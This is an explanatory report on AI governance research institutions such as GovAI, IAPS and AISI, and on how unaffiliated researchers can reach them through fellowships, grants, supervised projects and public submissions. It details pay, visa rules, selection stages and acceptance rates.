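# AI governance research institutions and how unaffiliated AI safety researchers can work with them

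## AI governance research institutions and what an affiliation provides

AI governance research institutions are think tanks, university centres and government institutes that study how people should develop, test and regulate advanced artificial intelligence. They write reports for legislators, advise AI companies on safety policies, test new models and train people who later work in government or industry. The field is young. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at the University of Oxford in 2018 as the successor to two earlier groups, the older of which dates from 2016, according to its own history. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says its full-time staff grew from around 30 at the start of 2025 to 40 at the end.

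Some people do this research without a post at a university, company, institute or government body. They are called unaffiliated or independent researchers, and the term does not imply anything about their ability. Some have left an institution, some hope to join one, and some earn their living in an unrelated job. Their status can change quickly. For example, a three-month fellowship gives a researcher an affiliation, but they may be unaffiliated again when it ends.

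### Governance research and technical governance research

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines AI governance as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. AI governance research is meant to inform the rules, institutions and company practices involved, and much of it is law, political science or economics. For example, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Machado and colleagues, 2026) examines how twenty jurisdictions that are not leading AI powers govern general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. The team designed a codebook, a fixed set of categories that lets several researchers record different legal systems in the same way. They then asked people who knew particular jurisdictions to check the entries,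 and the acknowledgements name twelve of these reviewers. This kind of research requires lawyers and local experts who are willing to help, but it doesn't require a laboratory.

Technical AI governance is technical work that supports governance, such as evaluating models, verifying agreements and securing hardware. One example is checking the location of AI chips. A government may forbid the sale of advanced chips to certain countries, but a chip that a company buys lawfully can later be moved there. Officials therefore want to locate chips without sending an inspector to every data centre. One approach uses timing. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after *t* seconds puts the chip within *ct*/2 of the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after ten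 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. In practice it must be closer, because signals move more slowly in optical fibre and the equipment adds delay. The harder problem is to stop an owner from extracting the key and answering from another machine, so the same research programme includes tamper-resistant hardware.

Reuel and colleagues arrange such problems in a grid. One axis lists six capacities that a government or an auditor might want: assessment, access, verification, security, operationalisation (turning principles into technical requirements) and monitoring of the wider AI industry. The other lists four targets: data, computing power, models and deployment. Chip location, for example, falls under verification and computing power. They also sort the problems by the reader's background, such as hardware engineering, statistics or cryptography, which is one of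 the paper's more useful features for a researcher with no supervisor to suggest a topic.

Reuel and colleagues' definition leaves out technical work that directly improves a model's safety or robustness, except where that work supports governance. Training a model to deceive its users less often is AI safety research, while designing a test that an outside auditor could use to check a company's claim about deception is technical AI governance, though both may use the same skills and code. A safety researcher who approaches a governance institution therefore has to say which decision the work would inform. Reuel and colleagues also call many of the tools hypothetical and speculative, and they warn that hardware built to reveal the largest training runs could help someone spy on ordinary users of the same chips.

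### The institutions by type

| Type | Institution | Country | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent nonprofit or think tank | Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | UK and US | Studies risk management at AI companies, regulation and the economic effects of AI; trains new researchers |
| | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | US | Studies AI and national security, controls on advanced chips and international strategy |
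| | RAND | US, with offices in Europe | Conducts policy research on many subjects, much of it for governments, including AI and security |
| | Institute for Law & AI | US | Studies legal questions that advanced AI raises |
| | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | UK | Advises government on extreme risks, including those from AI and biology |
| | The Future Society | US and Belgium | Works on AI policy, with much attention to EU rules |
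| University centre | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | US | Analyses the security implications of new technologies, often from large data sets |
| | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | UK | Studies technical and international AI governance |
| | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), University of Cambridge | UK | Studies risks of global catastrophe, AI among them |
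| Government institute | AI Security Institute (AISI) | UK | Tests the most capable AI models and funds outside research |
| | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US | Tests models and works on standards within the National Institute of Standards and Technology |
| | EU AI Office | EU | Oversees rules for general-purpose AI models within the European Commission |
| Technical group with a governance team | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | US | Long a centre of research on AI alignment; its governance team studies ways to verify and enforce limits on AI development |

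The types overlap. CSET is usually called a think tank, and its reports read like a think tank's, but it is part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service, so its staff work under university rules, while IAPS and GovAI can write their own. Government institutes differ more, because their officials may have to follow civil-service recruitment rules and public spending rules before accepting any work from outsiders.

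These institutions also publish different kinds of work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) draws on two literature reviews from the Institute for Law & AI, one on metaphors for AI and the other on models for international AI institutions, and on a RAND report about historical analogues for AI governance. GovAI's 2025 publications included a proposal for shared protocols that would tie an AI agent to an accountable user, and a comparison that found similar costs for a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. IAPS's *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* describes a narrower programme, directed at Congress, the executive branch and industry, with export controls on chips among its main priorities. A researcher with a finished study of European liability law, however good, would do better to approach the Institute for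 Law & AI or The Future Society than IAPS.

Institutions in this field open, merge and change their programmes often, so it matters how recent the information about them is. GovAI revised its *Privacy Policy* on 14 July 2026, and *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Qian, a research scholar there, responds to an essay that Anthropic's chief executive published in September 2026. CSET's web page for *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* changed on 24 September 2026. Author biographies in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (January 2026) list researchers at IAPS and the Oxford Martin initiative. The Institute for Law & AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience both took on people leaving GovAI's programmes in 2025. RAND, The Future Society, CSER, CAISI and MIRI are long-standing or official bodies, but a researcher should still check the institution's website to confirm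 that a programme is running before planning around it.

An institution's remit can change considerably while its staff and initials stay the same, as AISI's did. Rost (2026) gives the history in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. British ministers set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 without legislation, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By then its remit had narrowed from AI safety broadly to national security, and it no longer covered bias, discrimination or wider social harms. In 2023, a researcher studying how AI screening tools treat job applicants could have argued that the work belonged at the institute. That argument is much harder to make now, though the case for research on AI-assisted cyberattacks is easier.

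Rost also points out that the institute has little power over AI companies. They give it access to unreleased models voluntarily and can stop, and it cannot block a release. He found no British law in force by early 2026 that would change this. Rost acknowledges that his ratings of AISI are one analyst's judgments, but the voluntary access and the lack of a statute are matters of record. The EU AI Office has a firmer legal basis because it is one of the institutions that implement the EU AI Act, although Rost describes those institutions as unevenly developed. By early 2025, only three of the 27 member states had designated both national authorities the Act requires.

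People move between these institutions. GovAI's board of five includes the interim executive director of CSET, a senior researcher at the Oxford Martin initiative and a programme director at Cambridge. Former GovAI fellows and scholars have gone on to AISI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. An outsider who does good work with one institution is therefore likely to become known at several. These close ties also make it hard for someone whom nobody at these institutions knows to get their work read in the first place.

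### What an affiliation supplies

The most obvious thing an affiliation provides is a salary, and GovAI's accounts show what else can come with it. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024. About 60 per cent went on pay, payroll taxes and visas for researchers, fellows, managers and the operations team. About 20 per cent went on facilities and equipment, including the one-off cost of fitting out a new London office. The rest went on lawyers, accountants and other contractors, events and travel. So about 40 per cent, or close to $4.8 million, covered things that a researcher working alone must pay for, do personally or manage without.

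Most of this money comes from philanthropy. GovAI acknowledges support from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,916,898 to IAPS for salaries and other running costs, including the development of researchers. With a grant of that size, an institution can pay many salaries and keep people employed between projects. An unaffiliated researcher can replace the salary with a personal grant, paid contract work or savings. These usually come without sick pay, a pension or assured income for the next year, and the researcher has to write each application.

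Some funders will give a grant to an individual, but others will pay only an organisation that can sign a contract, keep accounts and return money if a project fails. An institution's employees never have to think about this requirement. A person or small group without a legal entity can sometimes use a fiscal sponsor, a registered organisation that receives and administers money for others. The funder pays the sponsor, which then pays the people doing the work, keeps the books and answers to the authorities for how they spend the money.

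Some institutions themselves began under another organisation. IAPS describes itself on its governance page as fiscally sponsored by Rethink Priorities, a California think tank whose operations department handled its administration and whose board oversaw it. IAPS later moved to separate from Rethink Priorities. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) reports that the Safe AI Forum, which runs international dialogues on AI safety, began as a sponsored project at the research nonprofit FAR.AI and became independent in 2025. GovAI left Oxford in 2021 but describes 2025 in its report as its first full year as an independent organisation, which suggests that another body handled part of its finances in between. It now consists of a US charity and a British subsidiary.

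These examples show that a legal body can be provided separately from an institution's other services. However, the examples are all organisations with staff and plans for several years. A sponsor takes on legal responsibility for whatever it sponsors, and one person planning one paper may find it hard to persuade a sponsor that the paperwork is worthwhile.

A visa is harder to get without an affiliation. Research posts cluster in London, Washington, Oxford and a few other cities, and a foreign researcher normally needs an employer's sponsorship to work there. GovAI counts visas among its ordinary staff costs. One exception is the UK's Global Talent visa, which requires no job offer, but most applicants need an endorsement from a recognised body, and past work at known institutions helps them get one. For many unaffiliated researchers, it is more practical to stay where they are and look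 for remote programmes.

Access to unpublished work is a less visible benefit than pay, but it may matter more to the quality of the research. GovAI reports a growing number of requests for advice from AI companies drafting safety policies and from government bodies drafting public ones. Its staff commented on company frameworks before they were published, and its director of policy and research was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It also holds closed meetings under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. A September 2025 meeting on Britain's place between the United States and China had 10 to 15 experts. People who attend learn which questions officials consider open, while others may spend months on a question that officials have already settled, as one researcher's attempt to work alone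 shows.

An independent researcher can run serious tests on public models. Anyone who can pay can use published models, and developers release the weights of some models for anyone to download. AISI has also released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, as open source. Unreleased models are harder to access. Even AISI sees them only when the company agrees, and companies have little reason to make the same arrangement with a private person who has no secure office and no confidentiality agreement. Technical governance research that depends on public models therefore suits an unaffiliated researcher much better than research on what companies are about to release.

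Supervision can include research management, editing and expert review as well as advice from a senior colleague. GovAI has a research manager and a senior research editor, and in 2026 planned to add another research manager. Luca Righetti's 2025 report there shows what thorough review can involve. He built a model that turns test results on biological knowledge into an estimate of risk. Under the model, if AI helped 10 percentage points more science graduates to synthesise pathogens as complex as influenza, and also helped them to plan attacks, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 per cent to 1.0 per cent. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction, then reviewed the report. Their median estimates were similar to his, though all the forecasts were highly uncertain. An unaffiliated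 researcher could also write to eleven reviewers, but getting careful answers from all of them usually takes money, an introduction or a reputation.

Of the functions an affiliation performs, supervision is probably the easiest for an outsider to find without a job. Structured programmes match people with mentors for a few months, often part-time and remotely. Schwab, Machado and their co-authors did their study of twenty jurisdictions in one of these programmes, Arcadia Impact's summer 2026 AI Governance Taskforce. In their contribution statement, they credit four people with investigation and two with supervision.

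The last thing an affiliation provides is a name that readers trust. This matters more in AI governance than in most fields because the field relies less on journals and conferences. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared research on AI ethics with research on AI safety. For ethics, they used the complete proceedings of two conferences, a total of 1,775 papers. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety, and noted that new safety research often appears as preprints and blog posts. They therefore took an existing collection and added papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers identified in earlier surveys, bringing the total to 1,780. This method is reasonable for a survey of a field, but a good preprint by someone not already listed would have had little chance of being included. A ministry official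 with twenty unread reports has less time than these researchers did, and probably decides which to read by the names on the cover.

Co-authorship is the usual way around this. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* has 33 authors, from Stanford, Oxford, GovAI, IAPS, The Future Society and elsewhere, and one of them, Mauricio Baker, is listed as an independent researcher. People who would not have opened a paper by an unknown researcher may open this one. But having only one such author among 33 also indicates that independent researchers rarely appear on prominent papers, and an author list doesn't show how they came to know their co-authors.

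Affiliations also vary in how closely they tie a researcher to an institution. When *The Future of the AI Summit Series* was written, Claire Dennis, one of its authors, was a research scholar at GovAI as well as an affiliate of the Oxford Martin initiative and an adviser to the UN Center for Policy Research. GovAI lists an affiliate who is a senior fellow at a Johns Hopkins laboratory. It also lists an adjunct fellow, Amelia Michael, who works at the Center for Technology and Statecraft and wrote the data-centre comparison during an earlier post at GovAI. Titles like these provide the use of an institution's name and some contact with colleagues. In both GovAI cases the holder already has a main post elsewhere, so it would be a mistake for an unaffiliated researcher to count on such a title as a first step in.

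Affiliated researchers give up some control over what they study. GovAI concentrates on chosen workstreams, including risk management, threat modelling and US policy, and expects its priorities to shift as AI develops. IAPS refuses money from for-profit organisations to protect its independence, but its staff still work within its focus areas. A political decision removed whole subjects from AISI's work. An unaffiliated researcher can keep working on a question after every institution has dropped it, though it is uncertain whether any institution will use the answer.

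### Four forms of uptake

Uptake is an institution's use of outside work. The institution may publish the work, fund it, cite it or act on it, and these four forms of uptake require very different things from the researcher.

An institution that hires a researcher mainly wants their future work and treats their earlier papers as evidence of ability. Hiring provides nearly all the functions of an affiliation, but it is the scarcest form because each post costs a salary for a year or more. GovAI's research team grew from 11 to 17 people in 2025, which was rapid for such an institution but added only six places. GovAI's three-month and one-year visits are temporary versions of hiring, and it has kept some of its one-year visitors in longer posts.

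An institution may instead supervise a project. The researcher contributes time and receives a mentor, a deadline and often a question that someone else considers worth answering. The Arcadia Impact study is an example, as are the short projects that MIRI and several training programmes have offered. These projects last weeks or months, and the researcher gets a paper, a colleague who can write a reference and a line in the acknowledgements. Pay ranges from nothing to a full stipend, and the mentor's institution does not have to use the result.

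Some institutions fund researchers who remain outside them. AISI does this through research grants, and CSET lists a programme of Foundational Research Grants among its initiatives. A call for policy proposals can work in the same way on a smaller scale, with a fee for an accepted piece. The institution chooses the subjects and judges the proposals, while the researcher controls the daily work. Legal rules on who may hold the money can exclude someone with an excellent proposal, so researchers should read them before they start writing.

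The remaining form is having a submission read. Governments regularly ask the public for written comments before they act, and people can comment without an employer, visa, bank account or supervisor. In March 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was collecting views on a national AI Action Plan, and IAPS emailed its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) under a public docket number. An independent researcher could have done the same, but IAPS had the advantage of several people to write the response and a name the reader might recognise. GovAI's researchers often do not have to volunteer their views, because officials and companies ask for them.

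The four forms also leave different amounts of evidence, which affects how well anyone can judge their results. A job or a grant produces a contract and usually a public announcement. A supervised project produces at least an acknowledgement. A submission may produce nothing visible, because an agency can change a paragraph in response to a comment without naming its author, or file the comment unread. If a final rule resembles a commenter's proposal, the commenter may have persuaded someone at the agency, or many other people may have proposed the same thing.

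## The Centre for the Governance of AI: three-month and one-year visits

GovAI takes in outsiders mainly by employing them for three months or a year. It gives them pay, a desk and a supervisor, and most choose their own research question. GovAI can take only a very small share of applicants.

GovAI began in 2016 as a group at Yale University, according to its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*. After it left Oxford, it operated under a fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures, until 2024. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes how the organisation more than doubled its operations team that year to take over the sponsor's work. GovAI spent $6.07 million in 2024 and planned to hire a fundraiser because it relied on a relatively small number of donors. The number of places for visitors has grown every year since 2023, but it depends on these few donors.

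The table gives the terms for the fellowships that start in January 2027 and for the one-year posts that GovAI advertised in 2026.

| Post | Length | Place | Pay | Who proposes the project | Permission to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal Fellowship, Research Track | 12 weeks | London | £12,000 | The fellow | GovAI can sponsor a three-month visa |
| Seasonal Fellowship, Applied Track | 12 weeks | London | £12,000 | GovAI or a partner organisation | GovAI can sponsor a three-month visa |
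| Seasonal Fellowship, Washington | 12 weeks | Washington, DC | $21,000 | The fellow | Applicants must already have the right to work in the US |
| Research Scholar | 1 year | Usually London or Washington | £75,000–£95,000 or $100,000–$150,000 | The scholar | GovAI sponsors UK visas, and US visas only in exceptional cases |
| Entrepreneur-in-Residence | 1 year | Agreed case by case | £70,000–£113,500 or $80,000–$180,000 | The entrepreneur | GovAI does not sponsor visas |

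### How GovAI selects seasonal fellows

The Seasonal Fellowship is GovAI's main programme for newcomers. Applications for the round that starts on 18 January 2027 closed on 12 July 2026. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* describes the selection process. Candidates submit a written application, and GovAI then asks some of them to take an automated test of abstract reasoning that lasts about 20 minutes. In tests of this kind, people usually have to find the rule behind a series of shapes or symbols, and they need no knowledge of AI policy. In August GovAI invites the remaining candidates to do a paid work test from home. It interviews the finalists remotely and checks their references in September, and announces its decisions in October.

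A candidate's employer probably matters least at the work test, because the assessors have a piece of writing or analysis to judge. But candidates must first pass the written application, where a thin employment record is easy to see. References come at the end, and an unaffiliated researcher needs one from someone who has watched them work closely, such as a former manager, a co-author or a mentor from a shorter project.

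GovAI judges applicants on the quality of their work, their relevant expertise, their judgement and their fit with the team. It defines judgement as the ability to choose between research directions and tell which are feasible. This criterion may be hard for people who have worked alone, since they have often pursued one question for a long time without having to defend the choice. It would help if they could explain which other questions they considered and why they dropped them. GovAI does not require a degree, but it expects the most promising candidates to have relevant graduate study, research experience or professional experience. The Washington fellowship also welcomes promising undergraduates.

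Applications close more than six months before the fellowship starts, and successful candidates learn the result only about three months before starting. Foreign fellows must also spend part of that time in the country where they apply for their visa. Someone living on savings needs to plan for the wait. In October 2026, GovAI was taking applications for the summer fellowships in London and Washington, which run from 7 June to 27 August 2027. The deadline for both is 22 November 2026.

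### What fellows do for twelve weeks

GovAI pairs each fellow with a supervisor from its staff or wider network. Fellows spend the first two weeks exploring the field, then settle on a research proposal with their supervisor's advice. They have about ten weeks left for research and writing. The result can be a report, white paper, journal article, opinion piece or blog post, and GovAI's research managers help fellows decide which would be most useful.

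Ten weeks is short for a research project, and fellows spend some of that time in weekly seminars, question-and-answer sessions with experts, skills workshops and meetings where they comment on each other's drafts. A study that needs ethics approval, many interviews or a new data set will rarely fit. A fellow who arrives with some of the work done has an advantage. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* reports that some of that year's fellows extended earlier work while others began on subjects new to them. An unaffiliated researcher could therefore use the fellowship to complete a half-finished paper, if the supervisor agrees that it is worth completing.

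Fellows on GovAI's research placements start from their own question, whereas IAPS fellows join a mentor's work. This freedom is more useful to someone who already has a good idea than to someone who doesn't yet know the field, because two weeks is little time to find an unanswered question that matters to a government or a company.

The London salary is £12,000, or £1,000 a week. It was £11,000 in GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025*. GovAI also helps pay for travel to London and provides lunch on weekdays. It expects fellows to work full-time and in person, so they will usually have to leave or suspend any other job.

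GovAI can sponsor a temporary visa for a foreign fellow in London, but in Washington it accepts applications only from people who already have the right to work in the United States. The first Washington round had the same rule and a stipend of $18,000, according to GovAI's *DC Fellowship 2025/26*. A researcher without the right to work in the US can therefore apply only to the London fellowship, even if the research is about US policy.

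GovAI makes some exceptions, but they mostly help people who already have a job. In Washington, it may arrange a part-time fellowship for a think-tank researcher, a government staffer or a local professional whose work is relevant to AI governance. In London, senior professionals and academics can email GovAI a CV and describe the changes they would need to take part. GovAI says it can sometimes agree to such changes for people with exceptional profiles. An unaffiliated researcher with a long career, such as a retired regulator or an engineer who has left a company, could reasonably ask.

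### The Applied Track

GovAI first tried an Applied Track in its 2026 summer fellowship in London. Fellows on this track do work other than traditional research, choosing from projects that GovAI or its partners have pitched. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists AISI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, FAR.AI and the Oxford Martin initiative among the partners in summer 2026. Past fellows have organised a series of events, managed a policy project, designed a training course for policymakers, written policy memos and built software to automate an organisation's internal work. The pay, length and selection stages are the same as for the Research Track.

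For this track, GovAI looks for signs of excellence in the candidate's own line of work, such as communications, operations, fundraising or programme management. It created the track because institutions in the field had trouble finding such people, and it lists operations staff, research managers and policy engagement professionals among those most in demand. An AI safety researcher who has spent years running a reading group, a conference or a software project may have a stronger application here than for the Research Track.

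The arrangement also lets a fellow spend three months on work that AISI or another partner has asked for, which is hard to get from outside, but the fellow has less influence over the subject. GovAI advises people who want to do policy research, or to explain research to policymakers, to apply for the Research Track instead, because its researchers do their own policy engagement.

### The one-year posts

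A Research Scholar spends twelve months at GovAI with a higher salary and more freedom than a seasonal fellow. The scholar meets a supervisor every week or two, has a separate mentor, and gets help from a research manager. GovAI's *Research Scholar* lists possible activities, including original research, advising policymakers, organising meetings of experts and launching a new organisation. GovAI prefers scholars to live near London or Washington but considers people elsewhere. It gives remote staff about $500 a month for a shared office, which makes the post more practical than the fellowship for some people who can't move. GovAI employed 14 scholars in 2024 and 15 in 2025, and aimed for 18 to 20 in 2026.

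Some scholars go on secondment, working temporarily for another body while keeping their post at GovAI. GovAI has sent staff to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, where two of them supported the Strategic Foresight Unit. A secondment lets a researcher learn how officials make decisions without first getting a permanent civil service job. An unaffiliated researcher probably could not arrange one alone, since a ministry needs an employer to make the agreement with.

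The selection process is similar to the fellowship's but longer. Some candidates do two paid work tests, and finalists have two interviews. GovAI expects some familiarity with AI governance and a convincing explanation of how the year would help the candidate. It also asks people in its network to recommend candidates, and says these recommendations are one of its best sources of strong applicants. This favours people GovAI's staff and alumni already know. An outsider who has worked with any of them should ask for a recommendation, and others can register their interest directly. The 2026 round opened at the end of July and had closed by October.

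GovAI cannot renew a scholar's contract, but a scholar may apply to become a Research Fellow on a renewable two-year contract. In 2025 GovAI offered such posts to three former scholars, one of whom, John Halstead, now leads its threat-modelling team. Other scholars have left for AISI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Microsoft.

GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* describes a different post for people who want to start an organisation. The post comes with a salary, partner funders provide about $150,000 to develop the idea, and GovAI takes no share in the resulting organisation. GovAI will also help nonprofit founders find a fiscal sponsor, so they can operate without their own legal entity.

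The entrepreneur can propose any project, but GovAI has published a list of organisations that it thinks the field needs. One would test AI models somewhat less capable than the most advanced ones, work that established evaluators often turn down for lack of staff. A safety researcher with experience of evaluations might be able to start such an organisation. Candidates send a short expression of interest and a pitch of no more than two pages, and take no reasoning test or work test. GovAI aims to decide within six weeks of a first conversation, though it does not answer every enquiry. The post would not suit someone who mainly wants time to write papers.

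GovAI's remaining programme, the *U.S. AI Policy Program*, is a poor option for most unaffiliated researchers because GovAI runs it for US policy professionals in government and think tanks. It is free and takes five hours a week for twelve weeks, so participants can keep their jobs.

### The odds of getting a fellowship

GovAI publishes the number of applications for the Seasonal Fellowship and the number of fellows it hosts, so readers can roughly estimate the acceptance rate.

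| Year | Applications | Fellows | Fellows as a share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 670 | 24 | 3.6% |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 0.37% |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | 0.45% |

The figure of 24 fellows for 2023 follows from GovAI's statement that 36 fellows in 2024 was a 50 per cent increase. The annual report gives two numbers for 2025. Its chapter on talent gives 81 fellows, a rise of 125 per cent, which is consistent with 36 in 2024. But the executive director, Ben Garfinkel, writes in his opening note that 74 people took part in the full-time programme. He may have left out some part-time fellows, though the report doesn't explain the difference. The lower count is 0.41 per cent of the number of applications. Either way, GovAI hosted about one fellow for every 220 to 240 applications.

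These percentages are rough because some fellows apply the year before they arrive. Those who arrived in January 2025 had applied in 2024, and some of the 18,000 applications made in 2025 were presumably for places in 2026. If all 81 fellows in 2025 had come from the 9,700 applications made in 2024, the rate would have been 0.84 per cent. The real rate for the 2025 cohorts is probably between 0.45 and 0.84 per cent. GovAI's more recent figures, of nearly 20,000 applications and more than 100 participants a year, give a rate of about 0.5 per cent.

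Other reasons for caution are that one person may send several applications, some people turn down an offer, and the totals combine London with Washington, where the work-permission rule excludes most of the world's population. And neither annual report gives the number of candidates who reach the work test, so candidates who reach it can't tell how much their chances have improved.

Between 2023 and 2024, applications rose more than fourteenfold and the share that succeeded fell to about a tenth of what it had been. The number of well-qualified people probably did not grow that much in one year, so many of the new applications probably came from people with little relevant experience. If so, a strong candidate's chances fell by less than the success rate in the table. But the strong candidates have also become stronger. GovAI reports that more mid- and late-career people from neighbouring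 fields now apply, and a self-taught researcher has to compete with them.

The programme has expanded but has not become much easier to enter. GovAI more than doubled the number of fellows in 2025, but applications nearly doubled too. Its plan for about 100 fellows in 2026 would add fewer than 20 places. Applying still makes sense because it takes little effort compared with the value of a place, and candidates who reach the work test are paid for it. But it would be a mistake to turn down other work in the expectation of a place.

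### What happened to the fellows and their projects

The clearest examples of work that continued after a visit come from the one-year posts. GovAI says past scholars helped define technical AI governance as a field, which very probably refers to the paper by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues. Other scholars used the year to start an organisation for international dialogues on AI. This description matches the Safe AI Forum, which GovAI lists among the organisations founded by its alumni. The forum has since proposed projects for GovAI's Applied Track and employed a fellow from the 2025 cohorts.

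Aidan Homewood became a Research Scholar in 2025 and is the first author of a paper on compliance reviews published that year. Many AI companies have written safety frameworks, in which they promise to take precautions as their models become more capable. The paper examines how an independent reviewer could check whether a company has kept those promises. GovAI planned more work on auditing in 2026. It does not report that any company has adopted the paper's proposals.

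Amelia Michael's comparison of data-centre costs in the United States and the United Arab Emirates came closer to being used in policy. She wrote it as a Research Scholar, when American companies were considering large data centres in the Emirates. She found similar total costs in the two countries, so lower costs probably did not explain the companies' interest. The United States had cheaper energy but higher construction costs and slower permits. Her estimates are provisional, because nobody had yet built a data centre of that size in the Emirates and she could not include the time needed to connect one to the grid. GovAI lists the cost of building data centres among the subjects it discussed with US policymakers in 2025, but it doesn't identify the policymakers or describe what they did afterwards.

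The projects of seasonal fellows are harder to follow. One Winter Fellow, who studied how people in Chinese online media discuss Western essays about transformative AI, was later listed among IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. In the other direction, IAPS reports that one of its 2024 fellows accepted a position at GovAI to work on international policy and standards. Such moves are a normal way to build a career in this field, but they can keep a researcher in temporary posts for several years.

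GovAI's own figures cover a larger group. It reports that about 60 per cent of its alumni hold a longer-term role in AI governance a year after the fellowship ends. The others are mostly in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields. GovAI includes AI safety among the other fields, so a safety researcher who returns to technical work with better contacts would not count towards the 60 per cent, even if the fellowship went as they hoped.

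The reported 60 per cent is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much difference the fellowship made. GovAI accepts fewer than one applicant in a hundred and selects partly for qualities that employers also want. The Winter Fellow who later joined IAPS had already worked at the Foreign Office and at a NASA research centre, and he might have found a job in AI governance without GovAI's help. The fellowship raised the share by 10 percentage points if half of the fellows would have found such jobs anyway, and by 40 points if only a fifth would have.

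In GovAI's 2024 survey of its alumni, the average respondent estimated that the fellowship had advanced their career by one year and increased their future impact by 50 per cent. Alumni know details of their careers that an outside analyst could not find out, such as which introduction led to which job. However, they have to guess what would have happened without the fellowship, and those who benefited most may have been more willing to answer. The estimate of future impact is also a prediction that nobody can check yet.

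A better test would compare fellows with candidates who only just missed a place. If GovAI ranks its finalists by score, the people immediately above and below the cut-off should be similar in ability and motivation, so a later difference between the two groups would mostly reflect the fellowship. This comparison would need a lot of people. Suppose 60 per cent of the fellows and 45 per cent of the others were in AI governance a year later. With 40 people in each group, the standard error of the difference would be about 11 points, so the 15-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 200 in each group, the standard error would be about 5 points and the same gap would be convincing, but GovAI hosted only 81 fellows in 2025.

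Some of the rejected finalists would have joined IAPS or another programme, so comparing them with fellows would measure GovAI's fellowship against the best alternative they could find. That comparison is more useful to an applicant choosing between programmes, but it would understate the value of fellowships in general. GovAI has built its first full database of its alumni's careers and intends to use it to improve its selection and career support. To estimate the fellowship's effect, it would also have to follow the candidates it turned down.

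## The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy: placement in a mentor's work

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) runs a three-month fellowship that resembles GovAI's in length and pay, and some people do both. At least four of the 27 people listed in IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows* had worked at GovAI or were still there. Unlike GovAI's research fellows, who choose their own project, most IAPS fellows join a workstream, a line of research that a supervisor has already begun.

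IAPS selects fellows before settling their projects, according to its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. It then asks about their preferences and looks for a suitable mentor among its staff and outside contacts. The mentor has the final say on whether to work with a fellow. Applicants can ask to bring an independent project, but IAPS accepts only a limited number in each cohort. The idea must be especially strong, the applicant must be able to work independently, and a supervisor must support the project. IAPS doesn't publish how many of these projects it accepts.

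Older advertisements can give a different impression. For the summer 2026 round, Effective Altruism New Zealand's *AI Policy Fellowship* described an independent policy project that fellows would conduct with a mentor's help, while a notice at Rutgers described collaboration on an expert's portfolio. The practice may have changed little since then, but someone who relied on the New Zealand notice could prepare the wrong application for 2027.

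### The terms for spring 2027

The fellowship runs from 22 February to 14 May 2027. IAPS expects to take up to 45 people, compared with 12 in 2024 and 29 in 2025. All fellows spend the first two weeks in Washington, where they meet their supervisor, attend training and develop their project plans. IAPS helps pay for travel and accommodation. For the remaining ten weeks, fellows work from Washington, London or home.

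| Place of work after the first two weeks | Fellow | Senior Fellow | Permission to work | What the place offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | $21,000 | $27,000 | Applicants must already have the right to work in the US | Desk, daily lunch, regular events |
| London | $21,000 | $27,000 | IAPS does not sponsor UK visas | Office space, fewer events |
| Remote | $18,000 | $24,000 | IAPS must be able to hire in the fellow's country | Online support |

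A Fellow in Washington therefore receives the same amount as a GovAI fellow there. The basic stipends have risen since the previous round, when they were $15,000 and $22,000 according to On Think Tanks' *Summer 2026 IAPS AI Policy Fellowship*. Fellows also get healthcare benefits and $500 for professional development. IAPS sometimes gives extra money for a career change, which could help someone with no job to return to. It normally expects full-time work but allows a few exceptional candidates to work part-time for a proportionally smaller stipend. Researchers who must keep another job have a better chance with the short remote projects in other programmes.

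Remote fellows meet their mentor every week, have weekly coaching from a fellowship coordinator and can discuss unfinished work with IAPS staff. IAPS is remote-first, so a remote fellow is probably less isolated there than at an institution where everyone else shares an office. But remote fellows miss some informal contact, and IAPS reports that fellows in Washington consider the relationships they form in the office one of the most valuable parts of the programme. Unaffiliated researchers often have few contacts in the field, so those with the right to work in the US should consider Washington, even if the extra $3,000 doesn't cover the cost of living there.

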